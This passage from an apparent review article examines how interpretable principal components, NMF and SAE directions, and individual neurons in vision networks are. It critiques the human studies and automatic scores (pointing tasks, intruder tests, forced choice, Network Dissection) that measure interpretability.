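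In the pointing task, people clicked where they expected the direction to fire in a new photograph. The score depends on how the heatmap's value there ranks among all pixels. A click on a point of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the maximum scores 1.

Suppose 70% of a heatmap's pixels fall below its average value because the activity is concentrated in a small region. A click on a pixel that ranks above 85% of the others is halfway in rank between the average and the maximum, so it scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, although random clicks on this heatmap would score 0.4 on average.

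In the describing task, people wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues originally called this nameability and scored only how well a description fitted the images. The current version calls it semanticity and has two scores:

- **Plausibility** is the similarity between the description and crops of the nine photographs, according to CLIP. Descriptions paired with images from a different direction score 0.19 on average.
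- **Agreement** is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction, according to a language model that compares sentences.

The table gives the median scores and the average confidence, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The two networks listed as ViT learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained to be useful for many tasks.

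| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but larger as a share of the gain over the 0.19 baseline. ViT-B's descriptions scored 0.083 above the baseline and SigLIP's 0.063, about a quarter less. ViT-B still scored above the four foundation models when each of six other models replaced CLIP in scoring the descriptions.

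Confidence was again a poor guide, correlating only weakly overall with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with PCs and NMF directions in older networks, so the problem isn't specific to PCs.

Colin and colleagues did not test any PCs, so their results can't show whether SAE directions are easier to understand than PCs. A pointing score of 86 also can't be compared with the 37.8% for PCs in ResNet50, because the networks, tasks and scales all differ. The design would need changes before it could include PCs. The researchers left out directions that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per network. A PC has a nonzero projection on almost every patch, so this filter would remove nearly all of them.

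Another of their findings hints that PCs would do badly. Across the six networks, the more a network's directions concentrated their activity in small regions, the better people were at pointing to them (a correlation of 0.91). Projections onto PCs are rarely zero, so PC heatmaps may be more diffuse and therefore harder to point to. But the correlation comes from only six networks, which differ in many other ways, and it compares networks rather than kinds of direction within one network.

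PCA has the practical advantage of giving the same directions every time it is run on the same data. Colin and colleagues checked how consistent SAE directions are by training a second SAE on each network from a different random start and looking for close matches to the original directions. The share of original directions with a match ranged from 50% in CLIP to 84% in DINOv2. Keeping only those directions changed a network's pointing score by at most 3.3 points, and lowered it in four of the six networks. The directions that recurred were therefore not noticeably easier for people to understand.

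## Asking people whether a direction shows any coherent pattern

Zhang and colleagues asked people to name every direction, so participants couldn't report that a direction showed no pattern. Other studies allow for directions that show none. Some show people a direction's images beside a scrambled or unrelated set and count the direction as uninterpretable if people can't tell the two sets apart. In others, raters look at the images and judge whether they show a coherent pattern. Most of these tests are easier to pass than a test of whether people agree on a name, and directions that mix two concepts can pass some of them.

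### Ordered and shuffled rows

Dey and colleagues tested AlexNet's PCs and neurons on 22 participants. To display a direction, they chose points along it, from the lowest value in their sample to the highest. For each point, they found the image patches whose activation vectors lay closest to it, then arranged the patches in a row in the order of the points. Participants saw this row and a shuffled copy, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. Dey and colleagues argue that people can't interpret a direction if they can't tell which row is shuffled.

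Principal components did better than neurons on average in every layer. The gap was widest in conv2, the second convolutional layer, and in fc1 and fc2, two later layers in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Guessing is right half the time, so someone who saw a pattern in only half the rows would still score 75%.

A row of images can show no coherent pattern because nothing changes along it or because the changes have no order. Dey and colleagues found both problems in 2020 when they tested several methods on synthetic stripe detectors. The images generated for each NMF direction showed no meaningful variation, while those for locally linear embedding differed a great deal but in no apparent pattern. *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) describes a simpler and much improved way to display directions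 that works for every layer of AlexNet.

In 2020, Dey and colleagues estimated that reading a direction's whole row takes about two minutes. At that pace, the 42 PCs that explain 80% of the variance in fc1 would take 84 minutes, while the 2,782 neurons needed to explain the same share would take about 93 hours. PCs would therefore have a practical advantage in this layer even if each one were no clearer than a neuron.

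### Whether the display favours PCs

Matching patches to points is reasonable because the patches with the largest projections onto a direction may also score highly on many others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. But the method may make neurons look worse than they are.

On average, each of the 42 PCs in fc1 accounts for 1.9% of the variance and each of the 2,782 neurons for 0.03%, so activations spread about eight times as far along one of these PCs as along a neuron. Moving from one end of a neuron's axis to the other shifts the target point only slightly compared with the distances between patches, so the nearest patches may hardly change, or may change for unrelated reasons. A neuron with a clear meaning could then produce a row that looks random, even though the patches that activate it most strongly might reveal the pattern at once.

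Dey and colleagues also took activations before the ReLU, so part of a neuron's row may show differences between negative values, which the next layer never receives. PCs have a similar problem, since two points along a PC may also differ partly in values that the ReLU removes.

In the worked example, where A and B never occur together, PC1 and PC2 both mix the two concepts, but PC1 would pass this test and PC2 would fail. Along PC1, "A rather than B", the nearest images show B at one end, neither concept in the middle and A at the other end, so people could easily tell the row from a shuffled one. Along PC2, "either A or B", an image with neither concept is the nearest match at every point except the last, where all three kinds of image are equally close. Shuffling that row would barely change it, so people would have to guess.

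### Why a visible gradient is less than a nameable concept

A person can pass the shuffling test by noticing that neighbouring patches look alike. Neighbouring points on an axis have similar activation vectors, so their nearest patches will often share a colour or texture whether or not the direction has a clear meaning. Testing rows along random directions would show how much of the score comes from this similarity alone. Without that comparison, the results are good evidence that people find more order along PCs than along neurons in this display, but weaker evidence that they understand what the PCs represent.

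A real gradient may also have no obvious name. Dey and colleagues mention a path through InceptionV1's activation space along which foliage becomes more or less blurred. Most people could put those images in order, but if they were asked to describe the pattern in a word or two, some might write "leaves" and others "out of focus".

This is why PCs can do well in the AlexNet study, where people only had to recognise an order, and badly in Zhang and colleagues' matching task. Showing the whole axis suits PCs because many of them are contrasts, but the AlexNet study did not include NMF directions or any other learned concept vectors. Dey and colleagues also put PCs from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer in an online viewer, but their user study covered only AlexNet.

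### Finding the image that does not belong

In an intruder test, people see several images from one direction and one from elsewhere, and the direction fails if they can't pick out the odd one. Graziani and colleagues gave such a test to 30 people, using the concept vectors they had found in Inception-V3 by ranking singular vectors and splitting them into clusters. Each of the ten questions showed five images, four from one concept vector and one from another, with only the 20% of pixels where the concept was most active left visible. Participants found the intruder 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

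Such a high score does not rule out mixtures. Suppose a vector responds equally often to two unrelated patterns, such as van parts and dogs, and the intruder resembles neither. A sensible participant picks the image that has no match among the others, and guesses if there are two such images. The result depends on how the four genuine images divide between the patterns:

| Split of the four genuine images | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
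|---|---|---|
| All show one pattern | 12.5% | 100% |
| Three and one | 50% | 50% |
| Two and two | 37.5% | 100% |

This participant would be right 75% of the time about a vector with two unrelated meanings, and still 56% of the time about one with three equally common meanings. If five of the ten vectors had one meaning and the other five had two, the average would be 87.5%, almost exactly what Graziani and colleagues observed. Ordinary mistakes on ten single-meaning vectors could produce the same average, so the score can't distinguish between these cases.

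The other two parts of the study make widespread mixing less likely. Participants labelled each concept from three masked images, and Graziani and colleagues judged all the labels accurate. Participants then said whether they agreed with other people's labels, and agreement exceeded 91% on every question. It was lowest for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal the visible parts belonged to.

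Accepting someone else's label is much easier than coming up with the same one. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to describe ACE's clusters in their own words, agreement was much lower. Someone who would have written "fur" may well accept "dog", so 91% probably overstates how often people would agree on a name unprompted.

The intruder test can also be too strict on directions that respond to a visual pattern rather than a kind of object. The images that most strongly activated the vector for the class "zebra" included a restaurant menu whose text formed black and white stripes. Next to three zebras, the menu would look like the odd one out, even though the vector responded to stripes in all four images.

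The human study didn't compare the concept vectors with plain principal components, unsplit singular vectors or neurons. It is evidence that people see coherent patterns in the finished concept vectors, but it can't show how much splitting the singular vectors helped.

### Counting the image clusters along a direction

Graziani and colleagues compared unsplit singular vectors with neurons using an algorithm instead of participants. In one late layer of Inception-V3, they ran their method's clustering step on both and counted the clusters that each direction's top images formed. By this standard, a direction is mixed if its images form two or more clusters.

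Most singular vectors formed a single cluster, while many neurons formed at least two. The singular vectors are PCs computed without centring the data, so this result supports the same conclusion as the AlexNet user study, using a newer network and a different test. Graziani and colleagues also checked whether their method had just rediscovered individual neurons. The cosine similarity between their concept vectors and any neuron was consistently below 0.5 across five layers.

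Some singular vectors were still mixtures, including the "police van" vector described earlier, which also responded to dogs. Another had three clusters of images, of babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Someone who looked at only a few of that vector's top images might see just babies and teddy bears, and choose a plausible label such as "childhood" that leaves out the necklaces. Looking at more images, or clustering them first, makes this error less likely.

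A cluster count depends on how close the activation vectors are, and people may group the images differently. Two shades of fur might form separate clusters, or two unrelated objects might fall into one.

The measure may also favour the leading singular vectors. Images that score highly on a high-variance direction share a large part of their activation vectors, which makes those vectors more similar. A neuron is one of 2,048 coordinates, so its top images can differ in all the others. This bias can't easily explain the whole result, because the count covered every singular vector in the layer, including those with little variance.

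### When researchers give the verdict

Some researchers have judged PCs uninterpretable after looking at the components themselves. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. They collected its internal activations while it generated images of a concept such as "a nurse", and computed 50 PCs for each concept. To show what a PC does, they regenerated the same images with that PC removed.

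They displayed the top five PCs for four concepts and found most of them "not easily interpretable". By their standard, a PC is interpretable only if removing it causes a coherent change in meaning across the test images.

Judging a direction by whether removing it has one consistent effect works poorly for PCs. Suppose a PC runs from dark scenes to bright ones. Removing it sets every image's projection to zero, the average, so dark scenes become brighter and bright scenes darker, and a person comparing the images might see no consistent effect. Adding the same amount of the PC to every image would be a fairer test, because each image would move the same way along the axis.

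The inspection covered only 20 PCs, with no independent raters, and PCA was a baseline for the researchers' own method, Conceptor. Conceptor describes a concept as a weighted list of words, so its parts are already named. Chefer and colleagues also ran a user study, in which participants preferred Conceptor's word lists in 70% of 160 choices, but it compared Conceptor only with two other methods that produce text. The researchers judged NMF and k-means uninterpretable as well, although their illustrations show only PCs. The inspection is therefore fairly weak evidence against PCs and provides almost no evidence about whether learned concept vectors would have done better in the same network.

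PCA preserved the generated images slightly better than the other two factorisation methods. On a scale where 100 means identical according to CLIP, images rebuilt from PCs scored 83.0 for similarity to the originals, compared with 82.5 for k-means and 80.0 for NMF. NMF was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to discard the negative activations before using it.

### Ratings that allow "not interpretable"

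In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used a more careful procedure. Two raters decided whether each dimension reflected a single concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable. Both worked in the researchers' laboratory, but they didn't know whether a dimension came from a network or from human judgements. They agreed 90% of the time, and a third rater settled the remaining cases.

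The dimensions were learned, so the ratings aren't evidence about PCs. Mahner and colleagues obtained them from the second-to-last layer of VGG16 in three steps:

1. They took 20 million random sets of three images and multiplied the activation vectors in each pair, coordinate by coordinate, adding up the results. The pair with the largest total counted as the most similar, and the remaining image as the odd one out.
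2. They trained a set of non-negative dimensions, with most values near zero, to predict these choices. The training removed dimensions that mattered for too few objects and left 70.
3. They fitted a linear map from the layer's activations to the dimensions. It explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension, so each one corresponds fairly closely to a direction in the layer.

The human set consists of 68 comparable dimensions trained on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by people. The raters found a smaller share of uninterpretable dimensions in this set than in any of the five networks tested. Weighted by how strongly the images expressed them, uninterpretable dimensions made up 8.02% of the VGG16 set and 3.83% of the human set.

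These ratings show that learned directions can be uninterpretable too. The dimensions were non-negative, like NMF directions, and mostly inactive, like SAE directions, yet some still made no sense to the raters. Mahner and colleagues also conclude that sparsity and non-negativity don't guarantee interpretability.

The 90% agreement is harder to judge because two raters who each called a random nine in ten dimensions a single concept would still agree at least 81% of the time. When the raters had to classify dimensions as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, agreement fell to 82%. They put nearly the same share of network and human dimensions in the "unclear" category (6 of 70 for VGG16 and 5 of 68 for humans).

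A dimension whose top images suggest a single concept can also represent something broader. Mahner and colleagues matched an animal dimension from VGG16 with its closest human counterpart and looked for images on which the two disagreed. Some animals had very low values on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh had high ones. A rater who saw only the highest-scoring images could reasonably have called it "animals".

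Showing images from further down the ranking helps catch this. When Mahner and colleagues asked 12 other people to label the VGG16 dimensions, each person saw 30 images in five rows. The top row held the most important images for the dimension, and the lower rows held images from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. These rows cover less of the axis than those in the AlexNet study, but they show whether a pattern persists beyond the top few images.

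### Structure along low-variance PCs in brain data

The AlexNet study compared the highest-variance PCs with the highest-variance neurons, which leaves open whether people see a coherent pattern along later PCs. Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, tested this on a human brain instead of a neural network. They applied PCA to scans of a middle region of the visual system, taken while one person viewed tens of thousands of photographs.

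Han and colleagues tested 40 of the first 100 PCs in two experiments, with 80 and 74 people. For each PC, participants saw a group of photographs from one end of the axis and a group of randomly sampled ones, and chose the group whose images were more similar to each other. They did significantly better than chance on 18 of the 40 PCs, which were spread over the whole range even though the variance falls by orders of magnitude from the first PCs to the last.

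Some passing PCs were much easier to name than others. The photographs at one end of PC 6 showed human and animal faces, a theme most people could name. Those at one end of PC 90 came from mixed categories and had no apparent theme, but participants could still reliably tell them from random photographs. They must have noticed some resemblance, such as a similar layout or texture, even if they couldn't say what it was.

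A PC failed this test if the average score was not significantly above 50%. With 74 or 80 people, even a modest advantage over guessing can be significant, so a PC could pass even if most participants saw no clear pattern. A PC that failed might still have some structure, because detecting a faint resemblance might take more participants.

Han and colleagues call PC 90 "behaviorally relevant" rather than interpretable, a word they reserve for dimensions with a semantic label or a distinctive visual feature. The AlexNet study measured interpretability by whether people could tell a direction's images from a random arrangement. The same PC could therefore count as interpretable in one study but not in the other, even if people saw the same thing in its images.

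## Testing learned concept vectors against neurons by forced choice

Han and colleagues had people choose between two groups of photographs. Researchers who study image classifiers use a similar forced choice, including in a large human study that compared learned concept vectors with neurons.

### The protocol

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to find out whether people can predict what activates a neuron. In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new images, called queries, one that activates the neuron strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant tries to pick the strongly activating query, and guessing is right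 50% of the time.

In InceptionV1, people got 92% right when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to excite the neuron. With no reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, they got 73% right after seeing one strongly activating photograph, and 91% after seeing nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose extreme queries to measure the best performance people could reach. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran the test on nine networks, and people scored 83% on ResNet50's neurons. When the researchers drew the queries from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply. A high score on extreme queries therefore shows that people recognise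 a neuron's strongest responses, but it is weak evidence that they understand its ordinary ones.

### Neurons and their matched directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used the same test to compare neurons with directions from CRAFT, the NMF method that works on image crops. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and collected 16,835 responses. The results come from the 392 people who passed checks on their practice trials, attention and completion time. Each person saw either neurons or NMF directions, with a different one in each of 40 trials.

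For ResNet50, they started from 80 neurons across 43 layers that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. NMF needs non-negative activations, so they replaced neurons in convolutional layers with their counterparts after the next normalisation step and ReLU. For VGG16, they picked 80 neurons at random from 11 layers.

They then used NMF to learn ten directions for each neuron, which should separate the patterns it responds to, and matched the neuron with the direction that was active most often. A random choice might have picked a direction that captured only noise. Choosing the direction with the most influence on the network's predictions would have favoured NMF, because they had not chosen the neurons that way.

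Colin and colleagues also checked that the NMF directions mattered to the network. For the 300 images that most activated each direction or neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the class score. NMF directions and neurons did not differ significantly in importance in ResNet50, but the NMF directions were slightly more important in VGG16.

People did significantly better with NMF directions in all three experiments:

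| Experiment | Network | Weakly activating images | NMF directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| 2 | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| 3 | VGG16 | Matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

After the same correction for lucky guesses as in the matching task, people knew 67% of the answers for NMF directions and 58% for neurons in experiment 1, 70% and 52% in experiment 2, and 63% and 54% in experiment 3.

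Scores for the same kind of direction can differ by several points between studies. ResNet50's neurons scored 83.0% in 2023 and 78.8% in experiment 1, with the same task and nearly the same neurons. Colin and colleagues reasonably treat this as a replication, but the 4.2-point difference is almost as large as the 4.7-point gap between NMF directions and neurons in that experiment. Comparing these scores with a PC score from another study would therefore be unsafe.

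The significance tests also compare results across participants rather than across directions. They show that other people would probably also do better with these 80 NMF directions, but they don't measure how much the gap would change with a different 80.

The matching rule affects what the gap means. The test may compare a neuron that responds to cats and cars with a direction that responds only to cats. The direction is easier to recognise, but explaining the whole neuron would also require a direction for cars.

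### Ruling out monkeys

In one trial of experiment 1, the weakly activating images showed monkeys. The strongly activating images had no obvious common feature, but the neuron was clearly not a monkey detector. A participant could therefore rule out a query that showed a monkey without knowing what the neuron responded to.

Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound. A neuron that detects fish scales, for example, responds most to fish and least to something quite different, such as dogs. People can then solve the trial by sorting the images into fish and dogs, without noticing the scales.

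To control for this in experiments 2 and 3, the researchers searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating images. If they couldn't find enough, they moved up WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and accepted matches in a broader category. They matched every neuron but one within four steps, and dropped that one from both conditions.

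With the control, accuracy on ResNet50's neurons fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, while accuracy on NMF directions rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. The rise could be chance, but the fall is a little too large for that, which suggests that the confound had helped people more with neurons. This would make sense if people use elimination mainly when they can't find a pattern.

Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked. One reason may be that the matching was broad. "Carnivore" is four steps above "tabby" in WordNet, so photographs of dogs could count as a match for photographs of cats.

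The elimination experiment described earlier, from the later study by Colin and colleagues, used the version of this test without matched categories. Participants probably got their clue from the weakly activating images, since people in the 2020 study performed near chance when they saw no reference images.

Accounting for the baselines from that experiment, 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, can change which network ranks higher. In 2023, ResNet50's neurons scored 83% and the transformer's scored 80%, but ResNet50 was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer was about 27 points above its baseline.

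Colin and colleagues did not measure a baseline for NMF directions. If that baseline were 65%, compared with 60% for neurons, the difference would account for the whole gap in experiment 1. This explanation is unlikely, because the gap widened in experiment 2, where elimination was harder.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used a stricter control with InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Both queries showed the same photograph with a different square covered, so the category could not reveal the answer. They asked people which version activated the neuron more. People got 67% right after seeing nine strongly activating photographs, and 60% with no reference images.

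The photographs therefore added only seven points. This suggests that much of people's success in the original test comes from recognising the general kind of image a neuron prefers, although covering part of an image may just make the task harder.

### Depth and the ranking of networks

People recognised NMF directions more easily in deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16, so depth accounts for about 12% and 14% of the variation in accuracy. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

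Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of NMF directions grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that accuracy on NMF directions rises with depth. Two correlations may not differ reliably even when only one of them is significant. With 80 directions and 80 neurons, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be chance, and the difference between 0.35 and 0.09 is borderline.

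The choice between neurons and NMF directions also changed which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when people judged their neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 was ahead when they judged NMF directions (85.1% to 81.5%). *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) had applied an automated version of the test to 835 networks and found VGG16 slightly ahead of ResNet50 on neurons (89.3% to 87.4%).

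Colin and colleagues explain the change by how widely each network spreads its patterns over neurons. For an NMF direction **d** in a layer of *p* neurons, they calculate

(√*p* − ‖**d**‖₁ / ‖**d**‖₂) / (√*p* − 1),

where ‖**d**‖₁ is the sum of the weights, none of which is negative, and ‖**d**‖₂ is the vector's length. The result is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one that weights all neurons equally. In a layer of four neurons, a direction divided evenly between two of them scores 0.59.

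The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions tend to be less like single neurons. Testing its neurons one at a time is therefore more likely to underestimate how interpretable the network is.

Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of greater superposition, but features that are merely rotated away from the neurons, like stripes and water in the earlier example, would also lower it. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that the score is consistent with more superposition.

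### Adding principal components to the test

None of these experiments included PCs, so they measure only the gap between NMF directions and neurons. Dey and colleagues found PCs more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, and Zhang and colleagues found them less interpretable than NMF directions in ResNet50. If both findings held in this test, PCs in ResNet50 would score between 76.2% and 85.1%, but both came from other tasks and might not hold here.

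*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared two kinds of direction in word vectors. In their human test of interpretability, directions from a singular value decomposition scored 46% and sparse, non-negative directions scored 92%. The two kinds predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. The interpretability scores are a reason to expect a gap between PCs and NMF directions in vision too, but not a good guide to its size.

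A direct test could compare neurons, NMF directions and PCs from the same layers, using the same photographs. It could keep most of the design by Colin and colleagues but would need several changes.

Researchers could fit PCA and NMF to a whole layer, using images from every class. Colin and colleagues instead learned a separate set of NMF directions for each neuron. If researchers did the same with PCA, using mostly images that activate the neuron, centring the data could remove the pattern they want to test.

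The rule for matching directions to neurons would also have to change. Keeping the direction that is active most often doesn't work for PCs because their projections are rarely zero. Researchers could instead match each neuron with the NMF direction and the PC closest to it in importance. Otherwise they might compare the leading PCs, which have a large effect on the network, with neurons that have almost no effect.

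Each PC would need separate trials for its two ends. The original layout takes its contrasting images from the bottom of the range, which for a PC is its other end. In the worked example, where PC1 is "A rather than B", a person could solve a trial by recognising only B.

To avoid this, each trial could contrast images from one end of the PC with category-matched images near the average. The researchers should report scores for the positive and negative ends separately, because a combined score could hide that one end is clear and the other incoherent.

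Even then, a unit that mixes concepts could pass the test. For PC2, "either A or B", the nine strongly activating images would nearly always include both concepts. A participant who saw that the images on one side showed A or B, and those on the other showed neither, would choose the right query every time. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could pass in the same way. Asking participants to describe the pattern after each trial, with the option of saying there are several or none, would help to identify these cases.

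Researchers should also measure a separate baseline for each kind of direction by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range. Drawing some queries from the 99th percentile would show whether people understand more of a direction than its most extreme images.

Such a study would be affordable. It would have eight conditions: neurons, NMF directions and the two ends of PCs, plus a baseline for each of these four. Colin and colleagues aimed for at least 60 people per condition. With that target, and if the same share of people passed the checks as before, the study would need about 590 people. Paying each person $2.75 would cost about $1,600.

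That sample would be large enough to show whether PCs score between neurons and NMF directions. In ResNet50, a score halfway between the two would be about 4.4 points from each, or roughly four standard errors, counting only the variation between participants.

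## Scoring directions automatically on standard vision networks

A study like the one proposed above could test people on perhaps 80 PCs, but ResNet50's last block has 2,048, and automatic scores can cover all of them. Some scores compare a direction's activations with image regions that people have labelled. Others use a second network to check whether a direction's images look alike or fit a description.

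### Comparing activation maps with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron as a detector and measures how well it picks out labelled regions. The labels cover 1,197 concepts and come from Broden, the collection that Fong and Vedaldi also used. The same procedure works for any direction if projections onto that direction replace the neuron's activations.

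1. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's label map, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). Both counts are totals over all images with labels of the same category, such as objects or textures.
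4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total, of which 2,000 show dogs. A direction marks 500 pixels, and 300 of them fall on dogs. Its IoU for "dog" is 300 / (500 + 2,000 − 300), or about 0.14, so it counts as a dog detector. If it had marked 500 pixels at random, about 10 would have fallen on dogs, for an IoU of about 0.004.

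The cut-off is well above chance but still lenient. If only 100 of the 500 marked pixels were on dogs, the IoU would be 0.042, and the direction would count as a dog detector even though 80% of the marked pixels show something else. Both PCs in the earlier worked example would probably pass. PC1's strongest responses ("A rather than B") all come from A. PC2's strongest responses ("either A or B") come from both, but half the marked pixels would be enough for either label.

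The fixed threshold also limits how well a direction can score on common concepts. A direction that marks 0.5% of pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for neurons in an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. The raters saw 15 images per neuron and decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The results cover only neurons for which raters had already accepted a human label. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect. A low score can mean that a direction has a clear meaning but Broden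 has no label for it.

### Rotating the axes at random

Bau and colleagues then used the score to test whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. They randomly rotated the 256 axes of conv5 in the same AlexNet and scored the new axes, which matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew.

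The rotation doesn't affect what the network can do, because the next layer can recover the original activations by multiplying the rotated ones by Qᵀ, where Q is the rotation matrix. Two sets of axes can therefore hold exactly the same information while one matches five times as many concepts as the other.

A full set of PCs is also a rotation of the neuron axes, apart from centring and possible reflections, so it preserves the network's function just as well. But the experiment doesn't show that PCs would lose 80% of the concepts, because a random rotation ignores the data and mixes all 256 neurons into every axis, with a typical weight of 1/16. PCA chooses its rotation from the data, so it could match or improve on the neurons under the conditions Leemann and colleagues worked out.

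### Rotations chosen for sparsity

Some rotations do improve on the neurons. In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues found such rotations by looking for ones in which few axes are active at each position. They scored them with two totals based on IoU. S¹ is the number of directions whose IoU exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals the sum of the directions' IoUs. S² counts distinct concepts instead of directions, so only the best direction for each concept contributes. If two directions detect dogs with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third detects sky with 0.1, S¹ is 0.6 and S² is 0.4.

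*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a requirement that the directions matter to the network, meaning that removing every detected concept from an image's activations should make the prediction as uncertain as possible. The paper compared both methods with neurons in the last convolutional layer of three networks. Each cell shows S¹ followed by S².

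| Network and training data | Neurons | 2023 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes (Places365) | 35.5 / 18.3 | 60.9 / 28.4 | 69.4 / 31.5 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 34.7 / 11.9 | 47.6 / 11.7 | 49.0 / 12.1 |
| ResNet50, actions (Moments in Time) | 90.8 / 16.2 | 124.7 / 18.5 | 131.7 / 26.9 |

Both methods clearly beat neurons on S¹. On S², the gains are large in ResNet18 but negligible in VGG16, where the learned directions mostly detect the same range of concepts more accurately. The researchers tuned the methods' settings on ResNet18 and VGG16 using Broden's labels and S², an advantage neurons can't have. They didn't tune on ResNet50, so the large S² gain there is more convincing.

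The 2023 paper also compares its directions with 660 directions learned from Broden's object and part labels. The learned directions scored higher on S², but lower on S¹ because there was only one per concept. The angles between them averaged 86 degrees in ResNet18 and 88 degrees in VGG16. Doumanoglou and colleagues took this as support for orthogonal axes, but the support is weak because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. In addition, the closest pair in ResNet18 was only 45.5 degrees apart, whereas PCA components must be perpendicular.

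Neither paper gives scores for PCA or NMF.

### Principal components in the same test

Doumanoglou and colleagues scored PCs directly in their 2025 work on pairs of reading and writing directions. They analysed the last convolutional layer of five networks, fitting each set of directions to images of all kinds instead of one class at a time. The table shows S², the total for distinct concepts. The PC and learned sets each have as many directions as the layer has neurons, but the NMF set has only seven-eighths as many, because a full NMF set would be the neurons themselves.

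| Network and training data | PCs | Neurons | NMF | Learned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Places365 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 37.8 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 3.1 | 7.1 | – | 19.1 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 4.2 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 32.1 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 3.5 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| ResNet50, Moments in Time | 3.6 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 33.0 |

PCs scored lowest in every network, at 22% to 44% of the neurons' score. In ResNet18, 512 PCs detected 63 different concepts at the usual cut-off of 0.04, compared with 204 for the neurons and 264 for the learned directions. The PCs therefore detected 69% fewer concepts than the neurons, which is not much better than the 80% loss from a random rotation in AlexNet.

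Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. In ResNet18, each patch exceeded the thresholds for 10 PCs on average but for fewer than two neurons, so the average PC was active on about 2% of patches and the average neuron on about 0.35%. Precision, the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct, averaged 0.25 for PCs and 0.69 for neurons. A looser threshold tends to let in more errors, so it could explain some of this difference.

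But PCs also did much worse than neurons on average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. Across the five networks, PCs scored 0.10 to 0.18 and neurons scored 0.26 to 0.43. The threshold affects average precision only through the choice of label, and is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Like the matching task, the test covers only one end of each PC. Scoring both ends would be fairer but would give PCA twice as many detectors.

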